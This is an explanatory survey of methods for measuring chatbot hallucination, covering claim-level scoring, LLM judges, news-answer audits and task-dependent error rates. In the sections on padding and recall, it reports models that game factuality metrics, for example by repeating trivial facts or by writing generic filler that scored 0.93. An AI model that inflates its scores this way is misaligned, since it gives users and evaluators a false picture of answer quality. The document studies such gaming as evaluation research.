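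A conversation with LaMDA shows why the first stage is useful. A user asked when Yuri Gagarin landed on the Moon, and LaMDA correctly replied that there was no evidence he ever did. After more leading questions, the user asked what Gagarin had collected, and LaMDA answered that "he also brought back moon rock samples". Before checking this answer against a source, the rater has to use the earlier turns to identify "he" and work out that the claim is "Yuri Gagarin brought back rock samples from the Moon". The rater can then see, for example, that the article on the first human spaceflight that LaMDA had cited earlier does not support the claim.

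In the second stage, the test is roughly whether a reader would accept the claim if it were preceded by "according to this source". A turn fails if any detail in it is unsupported. The test measures faithfulness to the source rather than factuality, which is a drawback if the aim is to find falsehoods. But raters have only one document to read, and someone else can repeat their work with the same evidence.

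Small talk is hard to rate as simply pass or fail. "That's interesting, tell me more" contains nothing for a source to support, so passing it would reward a chatbot for saying nothing informative, while failing it would penalise ordinary politeness. Dziri, Rashkin and colleagues (2022) therefore use three labels in BEGIN, a collection of about 12,000 model-written turns described in *Evaluating Attribution in Dialogue Systems*. A turn is "fully attributable" to the supplied text, "not fully attributable", or "generic" if it is too vague to convey specific information. The generic label serves much the same purpose as LaMDA's question about factual claims. Researchers can exclude generic turns from the denominator or report how common they are.

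### Unsupported statements in the training conversations

Many of these models learned from conversations written by people, who added material that was not in their sources. In the Elvis chat, the human partner with access to Wikipedia wrote, "My grandpa heard Elvis sing it live in Memphis," which no encyclopedia article could support. In *On the Origin of Hallucinations in Conversational Models*, Dziri, Milton and colleagues (2022) had annotators compare human-written replies from Wizard of Wikipedia and two similar collections with the passages supplied to the writers. More than 60% of the replies contained material the passages did not support. Models trained on these conversations produced such material more often than the people did.

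This figure is weak evidence of how often people state falsehoods, because much of the unsupported material consisted of opinions and personal experiences. The other protocols would treat the remark about the grandfather differently. LaMDA's raters would not count it as a factual claim, since he is unknown to the public, and a rater in the study by Shuster and colleagues could reasonably answer "unclear". But the finding matters a great deal for training. A person who mentions a grandfather in Memphis probably had one, but a model that learns to imitate such remarks will invent relatives and holidays, and it may learn to sometimes ignore the supplied passage.

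The human reply also affects the rating, because Shuster and colleagues showed it to raters as the "ground truth". It is a useful example of natural conversation, but raters should not assume that everything in it is correct or that a good answer has to resemble it.

Dziri, Kamalloo and colleagues (2022) built *FaithDial*, a collection of about 50,000 turns, by having annotators edit the unsupported replies in Wizard of Wikipedia so that each agreed with its passage. The edited conversations remained engaging, and models trained on them kept closer to their sources. This suggests that these early chatbots hallucinated partly because they imitated unsupported replies in their training data. The result is less informative about modern assistants, whose developers use far more varied data in post-training.

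### Simulated and genuine users

The crowdworkers in Wizard of Wikipedia discussed assigned topics, which ranged from e-books to toga parties. Chatbot users also ask for help with writing code, solving equations and understanding medical results. To cover more kinds of conversation, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2024) had two copies of ChatGPT talk to each other for *DiaHalu*. They edited turns that sounded unnatural and had the models continue from there. Scholars then labelled the dialogues, which included small talk, practical tasks, reasoning and factual discussion. The labels cover false facts, incoherent or irrelevant replies and reasoning errors, so a rate based on all of them would include much more than false statements.

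Simulated users may not ask what real people ask. AuthenHallu (2025) instead consists of 400 real dialogues between people and language models. Three annotators labelled the dialogues and found hallucinations in 31.4% of the message-reply pairs. The rate was 60.0% for mathematics and number problems.

The overall rate therefore depends heavily on what the users wanted. Suppose a model hallucinates in 60% of its replies about mathematics and 28% of its other replies. Its overall rate is about 31% if a tenth of the questions are mathematical, but 44% on a homework website where half the questions are. An average from genuine conversations is realistic only for a similar mix of users. AuthenHallu's chats also date from 2025 or earlier, so its rates do not describe current models.

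The mathematics figure also depends on how hallucination is defined. Fan and colleagues would class a mistake such as 1 + 1 = 3 as faulty reasoning rather than hallucination. Under that definition, some of the worst results in AuthenHallu might disappear even if the answers stayed the same.

### HalluHard: follow-up questions and compulsory citations

Real users rarely ask for references, so a rater has to guess where a claim came from. Fan and colleagues avoid this problem in their HalluHard test by making the model cite its sources. The test has 950 opening questions, 250 each on legal cases, research and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. A typical legal question is whether a witness may testify that a mechanic had announced a trip to his mother on the night before an alleged assault. A second language model, simulating the user, then asks two follow-up questions.

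For the three subjects with citations, a claim must pass two checks. The cited work must exist and match the details the model gave, and its text must support what the model attributed to it. Fan and colleagues give the example of a claim that SimpleQA contains questions about "time-sensitive knowledge". The citation is correct, so the claim passes the first check, but it fails the second because the paper that introduced SimpleQA says the answers should not change over time.

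Programming answers seldom cite anything, so the judge reads the whole reply instead. The reply fails if it tells the user to install a nonexistent package, or if its code imports or calls something that does not exist. For example, a reply fails if it calls read_jsonl in pandas, a popular Python library that has no function of that name.

The table gives the hallucination rates for the two models that Fan and colleagues tested both with and without web search.

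| Subject | Claude Opus 4.5, no search | Claude Opus 4.5, search | GPT-5.2 (thinking), no search | GPT-5.2 (thinking), search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Research | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
| Programming | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

Search halved the average rate for Claude Opus 4.5 and reversed its ranking against GPT-5.2. But Claude's rate rose slightly in programming, and GPT-5.2's rose slightly in law. The average combines different units, because the programming figure is the share of replies with any error while the other three are shares of claims.

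Most of the remaining failures are claims that the cited source does not support. On the research questions, search reduced Claude's share of claims with a bad reference from 38.6% to 7.0%, and GPT-5.2's from 28.1% to 6.4%. The share of claims that the cited text did not support fell from 83.9% to 29.5% for Claude, but only from 73.8% to 51.6% for GPT-5.2. Fan and colleagues offer the plausible explanation that many papers are available mainly as PDF files, which the models could not open from their search results. GPT-5.2 cited research papers more often, while Claude relied more on encyclopedic sources, so Claude's advantage may come partly from choosing sources it could read.

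The figures in the table measure whether cited claims are supported when somebody checks the citation, so they do not show that 84% of what Claude Opus 4.5 said about research was false. Without search, the model had to recall both each claim and its source, and a true statement with the wrong citation counts as a hallucination. The extractor selects only claims that come with a reference, so uncited false claims do not enter the rate. A lawyer or doctor would want to know whether cited claims are supported, but this is a much stricter test than whether a sentence is true.

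To limit costs, Fan and colleagues calculated the rates from a sample. They used 100 opening questions in each subject with citations and drew five claims at random from each turn, for a maximum of 1,500 claims per subject. They argue that this makes models comparable even if some make fewer claims. Sampling does keep long replies from dominating the average, but a model can still lower its rate by adding easy facts, because a random sample of a padded answer will on average contain the same proportion of easy facts as the whole answer.

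#### Who judges the answers

The judge in HalluHard is mostly a language model. One model extracts the claims, and another plans up to five rounds of web searches for each claim. The program downloads the full text of the most promising sources, including PDFs, and selects about 1,500 words of relevant passages. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini then decides whether the reference and the content are accurate. If it cannot decide, the claim goes to a model that can search the web itself.

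To check this judge on a small scale, two postgraduate students independently extracted and labelled more than 120 claims from ten replies to research questions. This took around ten hours because they had to understand the papers first. At about five minutes a claim, labelling the 4,500 claims from a single model would take 375 hours, and Fan and colleagues report results for 17 model configurations, so human rating on this scale would be very expensive.

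The judge agreed with the students' consensus on 97.0% of claims when assessing whether the cited work existed and matched its details, and on 87.9% when assessing whether the text supported the claim. The two students agreed with each other on 92.5% for the second question. An older automatic checker that reads only search snippets scored 81.8%, which suggests that access to the full text helps. The comparison included no legal or medical claims, and ten replies are too few to show whether the judge is stricter with some models than with others. Such a bias would matter here because the judge, GPT-5-mini, also wrote the research and medical questions and is one of the 17 configurations in the results.

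### Full Fact: the same questions every day

A chatbot can answer a question correctly one day and wrongly the next. The protocols above would usually miss this because they rate one reply to each conversation. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* (2026), from the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, reports on a benchmark that looks for such changes. Full Fact's staff put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. For the first report, they manually annotated repeated answers to 22 questions, ranging from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers.

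The fact-checkers compared the answers with their own benchmark answers and scored them on five criteria. Factuality covers accurate claims, hallucination and fair treatment of the evidence. Transparency includes citing good sources and admitting uncertainty, and timeliness means giving current information. Consistency means giving materially the same answer over time and across different wordings. Civic responsibility covers being balanced on matters of democratic importance and not amplifying misinformation.

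The chatbots answered many of the questions reliably, and none repeated the central falsehood behind some of the more sensitive questions. But they sometimes presented outdated information as current or missed a change in policy. They also attributed claims to sources inconsistently, and one model abandoned a coherent answer.

Another common fault was to present a rule from one part of the United Kingdom as if it applied everywhere. For example, patients pay prescription charges in England, but not in Scotland, Wales or Northern Ireland. A crowdworker who searched for the charge would find an official page with the English price and could reasonably mark "prescriptions in the UK cost money" as supported. Someone who regularly checks claims about British policy would notice that this is true only in England, which is a good reason to use professional fact-checkers.

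The benchmark has only 22 questions, so it cannot provide a general hallucination rate. Asking them every day for ten weeks yields about 1,540 answers per chatbot, but these are repeated observations of the same few subjects. They are good evidence of whether an answer is stable and much weaker evidence about other questions. Separating timeliness from factuality is helpful because an outdated benefit rate and an invented one need different fixes, even though both are wrong for someone claiming the benefit.

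Full Fact plans further reports over the next year and promises in *A benchmark for AI to build trust* to publish the results in full. Earlier in 2026 it ran a trial in which chatbots made dozens of major errors when assessing false claims. As in most outside tests, Full Fact could not tell which version of a chatbot people were using in apps or online, so it sampled three Gemini models through Google's developer API. It also reached ChatGPT 5 and Grok 4 through an API, without specifying a particular model. Someone who typed the same question into an app might have received an answer from a different version.

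## How people check a long answer claim by claim

LaMDA's raters gave one verdict on a whole reply, which works well enough for a sentence or two. ChatGPT's biographies in 2023 averaged about 155 words and 35 facts, and a single label cannot show how many of those facts are wrong. Rating each sentence separately helps only a little, because many sentences contain both correct and incorrect claims. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) found in *FActScore* that 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported information. A "partly supported" label would apply whether one fact in a sentence was unsupported or all but one were, and raters may disagree about when to use it.

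Min and colleagues split each text into atomic claims, which are short statements of one fact each, and report the share of claims that a chosen source supports.

### From a biography to a score

They sampled 183 people with Wikipedia pages, from different parts of the world and with different levels of fame. They then gave three commercial systems the prompt "Tell me a bio of", followed by the name. InstructGPT, an OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT, drafted a list of claims from each biography, and annotators corrected the list. A second group, freelance fact-checkers who had passed a two-hour test, gave each claim one of three labels:

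- Irrelevant: the claim clearly has nothing to do with the prompt, or it only expands on an earlier claim that turned out to be unsupported.
- Supported: English Wikipedia supports the claim.
- Not supported: Wikipedia contradicts the claim or does not mention it.

A biography's score is the fraction of its claims that are supported. A system's score is the average over all the biographies it wrote, and refusals are not counted.

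An invented example is the sentence "Elena Marsh was a Welsh botanist who discovered two species of orchid in Borneo in 1934 and later taught at the University of Leeds." Her Wikipedia article, also invented, matches it except that it places the discovery in Sumatra and doesn't mention teaching.

| Claim | Label |
|---|---|
| Elena Marsh was Welsh. | Supported |
| Elena Marsh was a botanist. | Supported |
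| Elena Marsh discovered two species of orchid. | Supported |
| Elena Marsh discovered the orchids in Borneo. | Not supported (contradicted) |
| Elena Marsh discovered the orchids in 1934. | Supported |
| Elena Marsh taught at the University of Leeds. | Not supported (not mentioned) |

The sentence scores 4/6, or 67%. If it had also said that Leeds is in Yorkshire, the rater would have marked that claim irrelevant, even though it is true, because it depends on the unsupported claim about teaching.

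The original results are now of historical interest only, since all three systems date from 2022 or early 2023.

| System | Claims per biography | Declined to answer | Score | Rater agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 26.3 | 0.5% | 42.5% | 96% |
| ChatGPT | 34.7 | 14.2% | 58.3% | 90% |
| Perplexity (with search) | 40.8 | 9.3% | 71.5% | 88% |

The scores depend heavily on who the biographies are about. ChatGPT's score fell from 80% for the most famous people to 16% for the most obscure. The scores also depend on whether irrelevant claims are counted. The published counts show that these claims stayed in the denominator. Without them, Perplexity's score would rise to about 85% and ChatGPT's to about 65%. Counting them lowers Perplexity's score more because it often copied search results that had little to do with the person.

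Labelling cost about $4 per biography. Min and colleagues assigned two raters to a tenth of the biographies to measure agreement. They attribute 70% of the disagreements to claims that were open to debate, such as whether Gerhard Fischer was an inventor. Wikipedia's article on him is titled "Gerhard Fischer (inventor)", but according to its text, Alexander Graham Bell had invented a metal detector decades before Fischer patented his.

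An unsupported claim may still be true. Min and colleagues searched the wider web for 30 unsupported claims that ChatGPT had made about little-known people and found that three were correct. In *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024), people used Google results to label 320 claims from several kinds of text. They judged 55% supported and under 3% contradicted, and could not settle the remaining 42%. The share of claims judged supported can depend heavily on the source. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) used an automatic checker on biographies written by small models. Passages from the person's Wikipedia article supported only two fifths of the claims that web search had supported.

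Later versions changed most parts of the method. VeriScore (2024) searches the web and checks only claims that evidence could settle, and SAFE (2024) replaces the raters with a language model. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version, keeps the three original assumptions: that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a claim, that every claim matters equally, and that the source does not contradict itself.

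### How finely to divide

Another rater might split the sentence about Elena Marsh into only three claims: that she was a Welsh botanist, that she discovered two orchids in Borneo in 1934, and that she taught at Leeds. Only the first is fully supported, so the score falls to 33%. A third rater might keep the original six claims and add that she was a scientist and that she discovered plants, which raises the score to 75%.

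Splitting a sentence into claims has no natural stopping point. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, give the example of a sentence saying that California and New York banned plastic bags. It contains one claim about each state, but it could be split further to yield "California exists". Song and colleagues' annotators complained that SAFE produced claims such as "3.2 is a number". Other sentences can't usefully be split at all, because their parts mean little without each other. Song and colleagues give the example of a statement that Andrew Johnson's impeachment set a precedent for reserving impeachment for serious misconduct instead of political disagreements.

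Min and colleagues' annotators merged InstructGPT's claims in 34% of cases and split them further in 18%, so they found the division too fine more often than too coarse. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) gives two tests for a list of claims: it should omit no fact and repeat none. A list for "Microsoft and Google released AI chatbots" fails the second test if it has one claim for each company and a third for both. Neither test determines how fine the division should be, but for comparing models, it probably matters more that the same person or program splits every answer in the same way.

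### Claims that lose their meaning

Splitting can also remove context that a claim needs. In an example from Metropolitansky and Larson, a sentence about a podcast on electric vehicles mentions "John Smith's support for government regulations". The extracted claim, "John Smith supports government regulations", looks complete but leaves out electric vehicles. A checker might find that Smith opposes regulating AI or healthcare and mark the claim false, although the original sentence was accurate.

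Metropolitansky and Larson test whether context missing from an extracted claim changes the verdict on it, because raters asked whether the claim "makes sense on its own" would probably not notice the omission. A program checks the claim as extracted, then adds as much context as possible and checks it again. For the four automatic splitting methods they compared, the verdict changed for 11% to 14% of claims.

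*DnDScore* (2024) found that claims with added context overlap more, because each one repeats information from the others. If every claim about Elena Marsh began "the Welsh botanist Elena Marsh" and she was English, a strict rater would have to reject them all for a single mistake. Context also can't be restored when the model's answer left out a name, date or other key detail. One of the researchers behind *VeriFastScore* (2025) read 401 extracted claims and found that about 10% were impossible to verify for this reason.

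### Sentences with nothing to check

Biographies consist mostly of facts, but ordinary chatbot answers can also contain advice and opinions, which lower the score if raters treat them as claims. Suppose a reply has six factual claims, one of them false, and four opinions. It scores 83% if the rater leaves out the opinions and 50% if the rater marks them unsupported.

Kamei, Shiono and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Response Generation Not Requiring Factual Judgment*, had crowdworkers filter sentences from FaithDial, the collection of edited Wikipedia conversations, before any fact-checking. For each sentence, three people answered up to three questions:

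1. Does it only agree, disagree or give feedback? If so, there is nothing to check.
2. Does it provide new information? If not, they classed it with suggestions and advice, which also need no check.
3. Is everything in it the speaker's own opinion, experience or feeling? If so, it needs no check. Otherwise it does.

A sentence received a label if at least two of the three people agreed on it. The word "everything" in the last question matters for sentences that mix a factual claim with other material. For example, one speaker says, "I don't know, but bamboo is the fastest growing plant in the world", and then guesses that there is plenty of it around. The claim about growth needs checking, so the whole sentence does too, but the best automatic classifier that Kamei and colleagues trained classified it as not needing a check.

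People need practice to identify factual claims consistently. Metropolitansky and Larson had three annotators label whether each of 6,490 sentences from Microsoft Copilot's answers contained a factual claim. The annotators' agreement rose from 0.44 in the first practice round to 0.72 in the final round, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. By their final labels, 63% of the sentences contained a claim.

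Automatic filters make different mistakes on these sentences. SAFE has no rule for them, and it extracted claims from 93% of those that people had judged to contain none. VeriScore did so for only 2%, but it found nothing to check in 32% of the sentences that did contain a claim. The first mistake tends to lower the score of a chatty answer, while the second may leave false statements unchecked. Claimify, Metropolitansky and Larson's own method, made the first mistake for 12% of sentences and the second for 6%. When a sentence mixes fact and opinion, Claimify keeps only the part that someone could verify.

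### Serious and trivial errors

In the sentence about Elena Marsh, naming the wrong island makes one claim false. Inventing the whole discovery might make only two or three more false, although it would be a much worse error in a biography of a botanist.

*All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a long answer to the question of how many planets the solar system has. If the answer says nine but otherwise describes the planets correctly, it scores well because nearly all its claims are true. To test this, the researchers took answers to 6,733 questions and had a language model change or delete the most important fact in each. One altered answer made Geronimo a leader of the Sioux instead of the Apache. FActScore fell by only about 5–7% when the key fact was wrong, and hardly changed when it was missing.

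This is roughly what one would expect, because answers to questions with a single correct answer contained about 22 claims, so one false claim lowers the score by between four and five points. Wanner and colleagues propose labelling each claim as vital, okay or less important, and calculating the score from the vital claims alone. The answers to these questions had only four or five vital claims on average, so one false vital claim would lower the score by over 20 points.

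Scoring only the vital claims suits questions with one clear answer. Importance is harder to judge in open-ended requests, and in this study a language model assigned the importance labels. A wrong dose in a passing remark about a medicine might be labeled unimportant to the question but still harm a reader who acted on it. Reporting the score for all claims alongside the score for vital claims would guard against this.

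### Padding and recall

The share of supported claims measures precision. As with the per-claim error rate, a model can improve it by adding easy facts. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *CORE* that a biography of Joe Biden could earn a perfect score by repeating "Biden is a human" ten times. Models they trained to produce obvious or repetitive text scored over 80% while conveying almost no information.

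Training can unintentionally teach a model to pad its answers. In one experiment, Amatya and colleagues rewarded a model mainly for supported claims and asked it for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez. The model said it had no information about him, described what garden designers do in general and scored 0.93 out of 1 for factuality. In their comparison, 36–46% of the biographies from models that wrote long answers contained true but irrelevant claims. Removing the claims that an automatic filter judged irrelevant lowered precision by 4–7 points. This probably overstates the problem, because two people checking a sample confirmed only 55% of the filter's "irrelevant" labels.

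Jiang and colleagues' remedy is to filter the claims before scoring. Their program drops any claim that follows from another one it has kept. It gives each remaining claim *c* a weight of

−log *P*(*c* | obvious facts),

where the obvious facts are statements such as "Biden is a person". A claim that is almost certain given those facts has a weight near zero, so the program favours more informative ones. Repeating a fact no longer helps, but the remaining claims may still omit what the user wanted to know.

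A model can also score higher on precision by stopping early. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, found that longer answers are less precise, mainly because the model runs out of facts it can state reliably. Min and colleagues give the example of a short biography of Mary I of England that is highly precise but omits how she returned to the line of succession.

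Recall measures how much of the necessary information an answer includes. VeriScore uses a simple version that sets a target of *K* supported claims, usually the median number of claims in the answers of all the models tested. With *S* supported claims out of *n*,

precision *P* = *S* / *n*,

recall *R* = min(*S* / *K*, 1),

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

An answer with five claims, all supported, has perfect precision, but with a target of *K* = 20 supported claims, its recall is 25% and its F1 is 40%. This penalises answers that are too short but not padding, because any supported claim counts towards the target. Measuring recall against a list of facts that a good answer should contain works better. Suppose an answer has ten claims, six of them supported, and covers four of the twelve facts on such a list. If the model adds ten obvious truths that are not on the list, precision rises from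 60% to 80%, but recall stays at 33%.

| Measure | Original answer | Padded answer |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 60% | 80% |
| Recall with a target of 20 claims | 30% | 80% |
| F1 with this recall | 40% | 80% |
| Recall against the list of 12 facts | 33% | 33% |
| F1 with this recall | 43% | 47% |

Padding doubles F1 under the simple target but hardly changes it under the list. Another weakness of the simple target is that it depends on which other models are in the test. Amatya and colleagues found that changing the group of models could move F1 by more than 0.1 for the same answers.

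Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, compile their lists of facts automatically. A program retrieves documents on the question, extracts facts and merges duplicates. A language model then rates each fact from 1 to 5 for relevance to the question and for importance to the topic. Weighted recall is the total weight of the facts an answer covers, divided by the total weight of the facts on the list.

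Jafari and colleagues conclude that models do much better on precision than on recall. This holds for biographies and one set of general requests, but on LongFact, a third set of questions, three of the six models had higher recall than precision. Precision on biographies was at most 14%, so the retrieved documents probably lacked evidence for many true claims. The quality of a list of facts depends on the documents behind it. Such a list also treats facts as separate items, and *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (2026) objects that it can't represent order or grouping. For example, an answer could include every step of a procedure but put them in the wrong order.

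### Marking the error or rewriting the answer

Raters can highlight the words that are wrong instead of dividing the answer into claims. This method, called span marking, shows exactly where the errors are, but raters often choose different boundaries. In "she discovered the orchids in Borneo", one rater might highlight "Borneo" and another the whole phrase. Raters can also edit the answer until it is correct, and the words they delete serve as the annotation.

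Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Annotating Hallucinations in Question-Answering using Rewriting*, compared marking the errors in an answer with rewriting the answer to correct them. They used 150 Chinese answers from Mu-SHROOM, a collection in which up to six people had already marked the errors in each answer using Wikipedia. Forty new participants rewrote 15 answers each, which gave four rewrites per answer. They were asked to correct anything false while keeping as much of the structure and style as possible. Half of them checked facts with Google and half with GPT-4o, and a word processor recorded their edits.

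The table gives the average number of tokens (words or parts of words) per answer that raters identified as hallucinated.

| Share of raters who had to agree | Span marking | Rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 195.10 | 269.18 |
| 75% | 87.25 | 225.66 |
| 100% | 30.20 | 156.75 |

The share of rater pairs who made the same choice about a token averaged 0.756 for rewriting and 0.462 for span marking, without a correction for chance. Liu, Chen and colleagues suggest that rewriting keeps people more focused because they have to produce an answer that reads correctly. Span markers were inconsistent about highlighting percent signs, and they marked part of the word "producer" in a description of a film-maker who was in fact a producer.

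The experiment does not isolate the effect of rewriting, because the rewriters and the span markers had different tools as well as different tasks. The span markers were limited to Wikipedia, whereas the rewriters used either Google or GPT-4o, with no significant difference between the two. The number of raters also differed, and six people are less likely than four to agree unanimously, so the bottom row of the table favours rewriting.

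More deleted tokens also do not necessarily mean more hallucinations. One answer said that David Sandberg's first film as a director was *Sex, Lies, and Videotape*, and that it won the Palme d'Or. The participant replaced the title with *Lights Out* and deleted the sentence about the prize. *Sex, Lies, and Videotape* did win the Palme d'Or, but the sentence no longer belonged in the answer. FActScore's raters could label such a claim irrelevant, but a count of deleted tokens includes it along with false statements.

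Rewriting is most useful when someone needs the corrected text, for example to train a model. Participants took about four minutes to rewrite each answer. Unlike span marking, rewriting can also reveal omissions, because participants can add missing information as well as delete errors. They added significantly more text when the question was open-ended, although some of it may have been optional detail. Separate claims are easier to interpret when comparing hallucination rates between models, because the number of words a rater deletes depends partly on the mistake's wording.

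## Separate scores for error types and subject areas

Checking an answer claim by claim makes an error rate more precise but still gives only one number for each chatbot. Some researchers instead score several qualities of the same answer, such as accuracy and sourcing, which helps developers decide what to fix. Others calculate a separate error rate for each subject or kind of question, such as law or biography, which helps users decide when to trust the chatbot. "Category scores" can mean either, and a chatbot that does well on one kind may do badly on the other.

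### LaMDA's quality labels

Besides checking facts, Thoppilan and colleagues had crowdworkers judge the quality of LaMDA's replies. The models wrote the next turn of 1,477 short conversations, and five people considered three labels for each reply:

- Sensible: the reply makes sense in context and does not contradict anything said earlier.
- Specific: the reply belongs to this conversation. If a user says "I love Eurovision", the answer "Me too" fails because it would suit many other conversations. Adding "I love Eurovision songs" makes it specific.
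- Interesting: the reply is likely to catch someone's attention or arouse their curiosity, or it is unexpected, witty or insightful.

A reply earned a label if at least three of the five people said yes.

A score for sensibleness alone would reward dull replies. Thoppilan and colleagues cite GenericBot, a program from research on an earlier Google chatbot called Meena. GenericBot answered every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "Ok", yet it scored 70% for sensibleness, better than some large dialogue models. It would also never hallucinate, because it makes no factual claims. Its replies are hardly ever specific, so averaging sensibleness with specificity would lower its score to about 35%.

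None of the three labels requires a reply to be true. The false remark that Rosalie Gascoigne inspired Miró makes sense, suits a conversation about her sculptures and is rather interesting, so it could earn all three. Thoppilan and colleagues therefore report groundedness and safety separately from quality. They do this for "debuggability", because they could read the replies that scored badly on one measure and find a remedy for that fault. For example, they trained LaMDA to use a search tool to improve groundedness, and filtered its draft replies to improve safety.

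"LaMDA: Language Models for Dialog Applications" averages its three quality labels (sensibleness, specificity and interestingness) equally to get an overall quality score. But when LaMDA chooses between draft replies, sensibleness counts three times as much as either of the other two.

The quality labels also depend on one another. The researchers asked a rater whether a reply was specific only if the rater had found it sensible, and otherwise counted it as not specific. They handled interestingness the same way, asking about it only if the rater had found the reply specific. This prevents nonsensical replies from earning credit, but it makes the scores harder to interpret. Suppose that 90% of chatbot A's replies are sensible and 72% are specific, compared with 60% and 54% for chatbot B. A has the higher specificity score, but 80% of its sensible replies are specific, compared with 90% of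 B's. B scores lower on specificity because fewer of its replies are sensible.

### Journalists' ratings of answers about the news

In *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, used separate scores to rate AI assistants' answers about news. In May and June 2025, 22 organisations in 18 countries put the same 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, all of which could search the web. The questions came from audience searches, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?". The organisers removed the assistants' names, and 271 journalists rated the 2,709 usable answers.

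The journalists rated each answer's accuracy, with a separate question about direct quotes, and whether the cited sources supported the answer. They also rated whether the answer distinguished opinion from fact, gave enough context for a non-expert, and editorialised, meaning that it added a judgement the cited source does not contain. For each criterion they could choose "no issues", "some issues", "significant issues" or "don't know". An inaccuracy was significant if it could materially mislead the reader.

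The table gives the share of answers with significant issues, calculated from the published counts except for the last row.

| Criterion | ChatGPT | Copilot | Gemini | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | 20% | 18% | 14% | 16% |
| Direct quotes (answers with quotes) | 11% | 4% | 20% | 11% |
| Sourcing | 24% | 15% | 72% | 15% |
| Opinion and fact | 8% | 6% | 6% | 6% |
| Editorialising (answers using the broadcaster's content) | 4% | 3% | 11% | 7% |
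| Context | 10% | 23% | 13% | 10% |
| At least one significant issue | 36% | 37% | 76% | 30% |

Gemini has by far the worst overall result, mostly because of its sourcing, but the fewest serious factual errors. If minor inaccuracies also count, Gemini loses its lead on accuracy, with an error rate of 50%, compared with 51% for ChatGPT, 46% for Perplexity and 45% for Copilot.

Gemini's answers often named a broadcaster as a source without linking to it. One answer attributed its information to the American broadcaster NPR, but none of its 11 links led there. The EBU and BBC suggest that they may have encouraged this by asking the assistant, in their prompt, to use the broadcaster's sources where possible. Few ordinary users make that request, so Gemini's 72% for sourcing may overstate how often they would see this fault. Because sourcing is scored separately, readers can give that result less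 weight and still use the other scores.

Across all four assistants, 45% of answers had at least one significant issue. An answer could be counted for lacking context or a link, so this is not a hallucination rate. The closest figure to one is the 20% of answers with a significant problem in accuracy or quotation, but the EBU (2025) notes that this includes outdated information as well as hallucinated details. For example, Perplexity invented two quotations in an answer about a strike by refuse collectors in Birmingham. Copilot named Francis as the current Pope and, in the same answer, gave the date of his death.

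The share of answers with a significant issue also varied widely between broadcasters, from 26% to 67%. Each broadcaster rated only about 120 answers, nearly always in a single language, and the EBU and BBC warn against reading much into the differences. Some journalists may have been stricter than others. Staff at each organisation rechecked the significant issues that the journalists reported, which would remove false alarms but would not find most of the errors the journalists missed. Broadcasters also have a stake in how AI companies use their work, and the report calls for more control over that use. This is a reason for some caution about the ratings on criteria that concern the broadcasters' own content, but less so about ratings of simple facts, such as who is Pope.

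The BBC had run a similar study of the same four assistants six months earlier. Among answers rated by the BBC, the share with a significant issue fell from 51% to 37% between the two studies. Problems in separating opinion from fact fell from 12% to 3% and problems with accuracy from 31% to 25%, but Gemini's rate of sourcing problems stayed at about 47%. An overall score would have shown the improvement, but not that sourcing, Gemini's main fault, was still as much of a problem as before.

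DW, one of the participating broadcasters, says in *News Integrity in AI Assistants* that the EBU and its members were looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. In July 2026, however, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* was still quoting the October 2025 figures. The closest successor is probably Full Fact's 2026 benchmark, which also scores five criteria separately but is a different project with its own questions. The 2025 figures are out of date as a guide to current assistants, since ChatGPT was then running GPT-4o, which OpenAI had replaced as the default by the time the report appeared.

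### How much the rate depends on the task

The journalists' ratings also varied by question. Excluding sourcing, 47% of answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake had a significant issue, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup.

In *HALOGEN*, Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues (2025) gave 14 language models 10,923 prompts covering nine kinds of task and collected about 150,000 responses. For most tasks, a program splits each response into small units, such as claims, software packages or references, and checks each against a source chosen for that task. The hallucination score is the average share of unsupported units per response, excluding refusals. The table shows the results for GPT-4, one of the two best models overall.

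| Task | What the program checks | Prompts answered | Hallucination score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write Python code | Whether imported packages exist | 100% | 4% |
| Summarise a news article | Agreement with the article | 100% | 3% |
| Simplify a text | Agreement with the original | 100% | 5% |
| Write a biography | Support in Wikipedia | 95% | 13% |
| Answer yes or no and justify it | The known answer | 100% | 86% |
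| Count and list items | A list of correct items | 100% | 63% |
| Find references for a false claim | Whether the references exist | 48% | 33% |
| Describe a meeting that could not have happened | Whether the model accepts that it happened | 0% | 100% |
| List more items than exist | Whether the listed items qualify | 39% | 65% |

Ravichander and colleagues report hallucination rates of 4% to 86% for the best models, although their detailed results put GPT-4's rate for summaries at 3%. GPT-4 averages 29% over the first six tasks, but that figure poorly describes its performance on any of them. These models are now old, so the spread between tasks is more informative than the individual scores.

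The last three tasks are traps that a model should decline. One prompt asks about the famous meeting between Friedrich Nietzsche and James Watt, but Watt died before Nietzsche was born. Any description of the meeting is false, so all 14 models have a hallucination score of 100% on this task, even GPT-4, which almost never gave one. The share of prompts answered is therefore the informative figure here.

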